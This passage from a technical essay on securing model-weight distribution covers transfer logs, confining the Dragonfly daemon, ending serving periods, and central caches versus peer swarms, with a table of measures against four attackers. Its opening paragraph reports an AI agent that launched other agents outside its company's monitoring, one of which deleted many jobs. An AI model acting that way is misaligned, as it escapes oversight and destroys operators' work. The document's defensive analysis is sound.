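Logs can't stop a copy that takes 112 seconds, but they are useful because the outbound limit can keep the weights inside for hours or days while someone reads the alert. The logs also have to cover all activity. In a case from Anthropic's August report, as described on ai.rud.is, an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. Copying weights deletes nothing, so a theft through such a gap might never be discovered. By January 2027,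 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

In 2023, Trail of Bits found that Dragonfly's logs seemed detailed enough, but didn't check whether they always contained what an investigator would need. Its audit also didn't cover how Dragonfly stores the logs, protects them from changes or raises alerts.

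### Confining the daemon

Dragonfly's file-access flaw was serious because the daemon could reach files all over the host. Trail of Bits asked the developers whether the daemon needed access to the whole filesystem.

The daemon needs very little access. An operator can run it under its own account with access to one cache folder, block it from gaining further privileges, and let it connect only to the coordinator, the seeds and members of its swarm. The model server can read the finished file from the cache folder but shouldn't be able to change it. The daemon should have no access to the model server's decryption key or the store's credentials. If the files are also encrypted, an attacker who takes over the daemon gets ciphertext and a certificate for one swarm.

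Lambda is a more thorough example. Each customer's program runs in its own small virtual machine, and the image appears to that machine as a plain disk. Brooker and colleagues considered a file-sharing interface but judged that its complexity would give attackers too many openings, so they kept the simpler disk interface and moved all file handling inside the virtual machine.

Confinement takes some effort to set up, particularly where other programs expect the daemon to write files to their folders. It also doesn't protect the chunks the daemon is supposed to serve, and an attacker who can exploit a flaw in the operating system may be able to escape it.

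### Ending the serving period

Hosts need to serve a model only while others are downloading it. A 140 GB rollout takes about 12 minutes at the speed limits in Kraken's sample settings, while Dragonfly's daemon can keep a file available for 30 days after its last use. If hosts stopped serving the model when the rollout finished, the serving period would be about 3,600 times shorter.

A host has to stop serving a model at a fixed time or on a command from the deployment system. A timer that restarts whenever someone reads the file would not work, because a thief's own downloads would keep restarting it. The daemon also has to close its port or refuse requests for that model. If the coordinator only stops listing the host, anyone who has its address can still download from it. For direct copying between GPUs, the equivalent step is to withdraw the memory keys.

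A few seeds have to keep serving the hosts that replace broken ones. If a company replaces two hosts a day, the seeds send 280 GB a day, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 23 seconds. After a large failure, the operator can reopen the swarm for an hour. None of this removes the copies on the hosts, so it helps only against attackers who come over the network.

### Central caches instead of peers

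A company could avoid most of these problems by not letting hosts serve each other. Lambda's workers download from dedicated cache servers in each data centre, backed by Amazon's S3 store. Brooker and colleagues contrast this with DADI, a similar system for container images whose hosts share data with each other.

With five caches for 2,000 hosts, only five machines have to accept requests for weights, and they can check permissions and keep logs in one place, but they also have to carry all the traffic. Five caches with 100-gigabit links can deliver 140 GB to 200 hosts in about 7.5 minutes, compared with a theoretical 11 seconds for a swarm. Delivering to all 2,000 hosts would take 75 minutes, or 19 minutes with twenty caches. A tree of caches can grow further, but each level adds machines that hold every model.

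In a typical week, Lambda's workers found 67% of chunks in their own local cache and 32% in the shared one, and took only 0.06% from S3. These hit rates depend on customers' programs having much in common, so operators of a model fleet shouldn't expect them for a new set of weights. The shared cache also stores each chunk as five parts on different servers and can rebuild it from any four. This takes 25% more space but keeps every chunk available if one server fails.

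If the caches are empty, for instance after a power cut, S3 could receive up to 500 times its usual traffic. Slower downloads leave more programs waiting to start, which adds to the load and can keep the caches from ever refilling. Lambda refuses new starts above a certain number for this reason, and Amazon regularly tests starting from an empty cache. A swarm handles a surge in downloads better, because every host that finishes adds capacity.

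An attacker who takes over a central cache that stores readable weights gets every model on it, whereas an ordinary peer in a closed swarm has only one. Lambda avoids this by storing only ciphertext in its caches. For a few hundred hosts with very valuable weights, encrypted files on a few central caches seem safer, provided the company can wait several minutes for a rollout. Closed swarms become easier to justify with thousands of hosts, or when a faulty model needs replacing immediately.

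### The measures against the four attackers

The table assumes that the operator uses each measure alone.

| Measure | Network observer | Outsider without a credential | Compromised peer | Control-service attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file before splitting it | Captures only ciphertext | Downloads only ciphertext | Can read only models whose keys its host can get | Gets ciphertext from the coordinator's position; with the issuer, may obtain keys under a false name |
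| A swarm for each model | No effect | Peers refuse the request | Can download only its own group's model | Can't add hosts to a signed list; with the issuer, can pose as a member |
| Speed cap on each sender | No effect | Little effect if many peers serve | Little effect if many peers serve | Little effect |
| Outbound limit for the fleet | Slows sending the weights out | Slows sending the weights out | Slows sending the weights out | Slows sending the weights out |
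| Transfer logs compared with the plan | Listening leaves no entry | Honest peers record the download | Honest peers record its downloads; it can hide what it sends | Peers' logs show what the coordinator leaves out |
| Confined daemon | No effect | A flaw exposes the cache, not the whole host | A flaw exposes the neighbours' caches, not their other files | A flaw exposes the cache, not the whole host |
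| No serving after the rollout | No effect during the rollout | Only seeds answer afterwards | Only seeds answer afterwards | Only seeds answer, unless the attacker can restart the serving |
| Central caches instead of peers | No effect | Has a few guarded machines to attack | Can't download from other hosts | With the issuer, can pose as any host to the caches |
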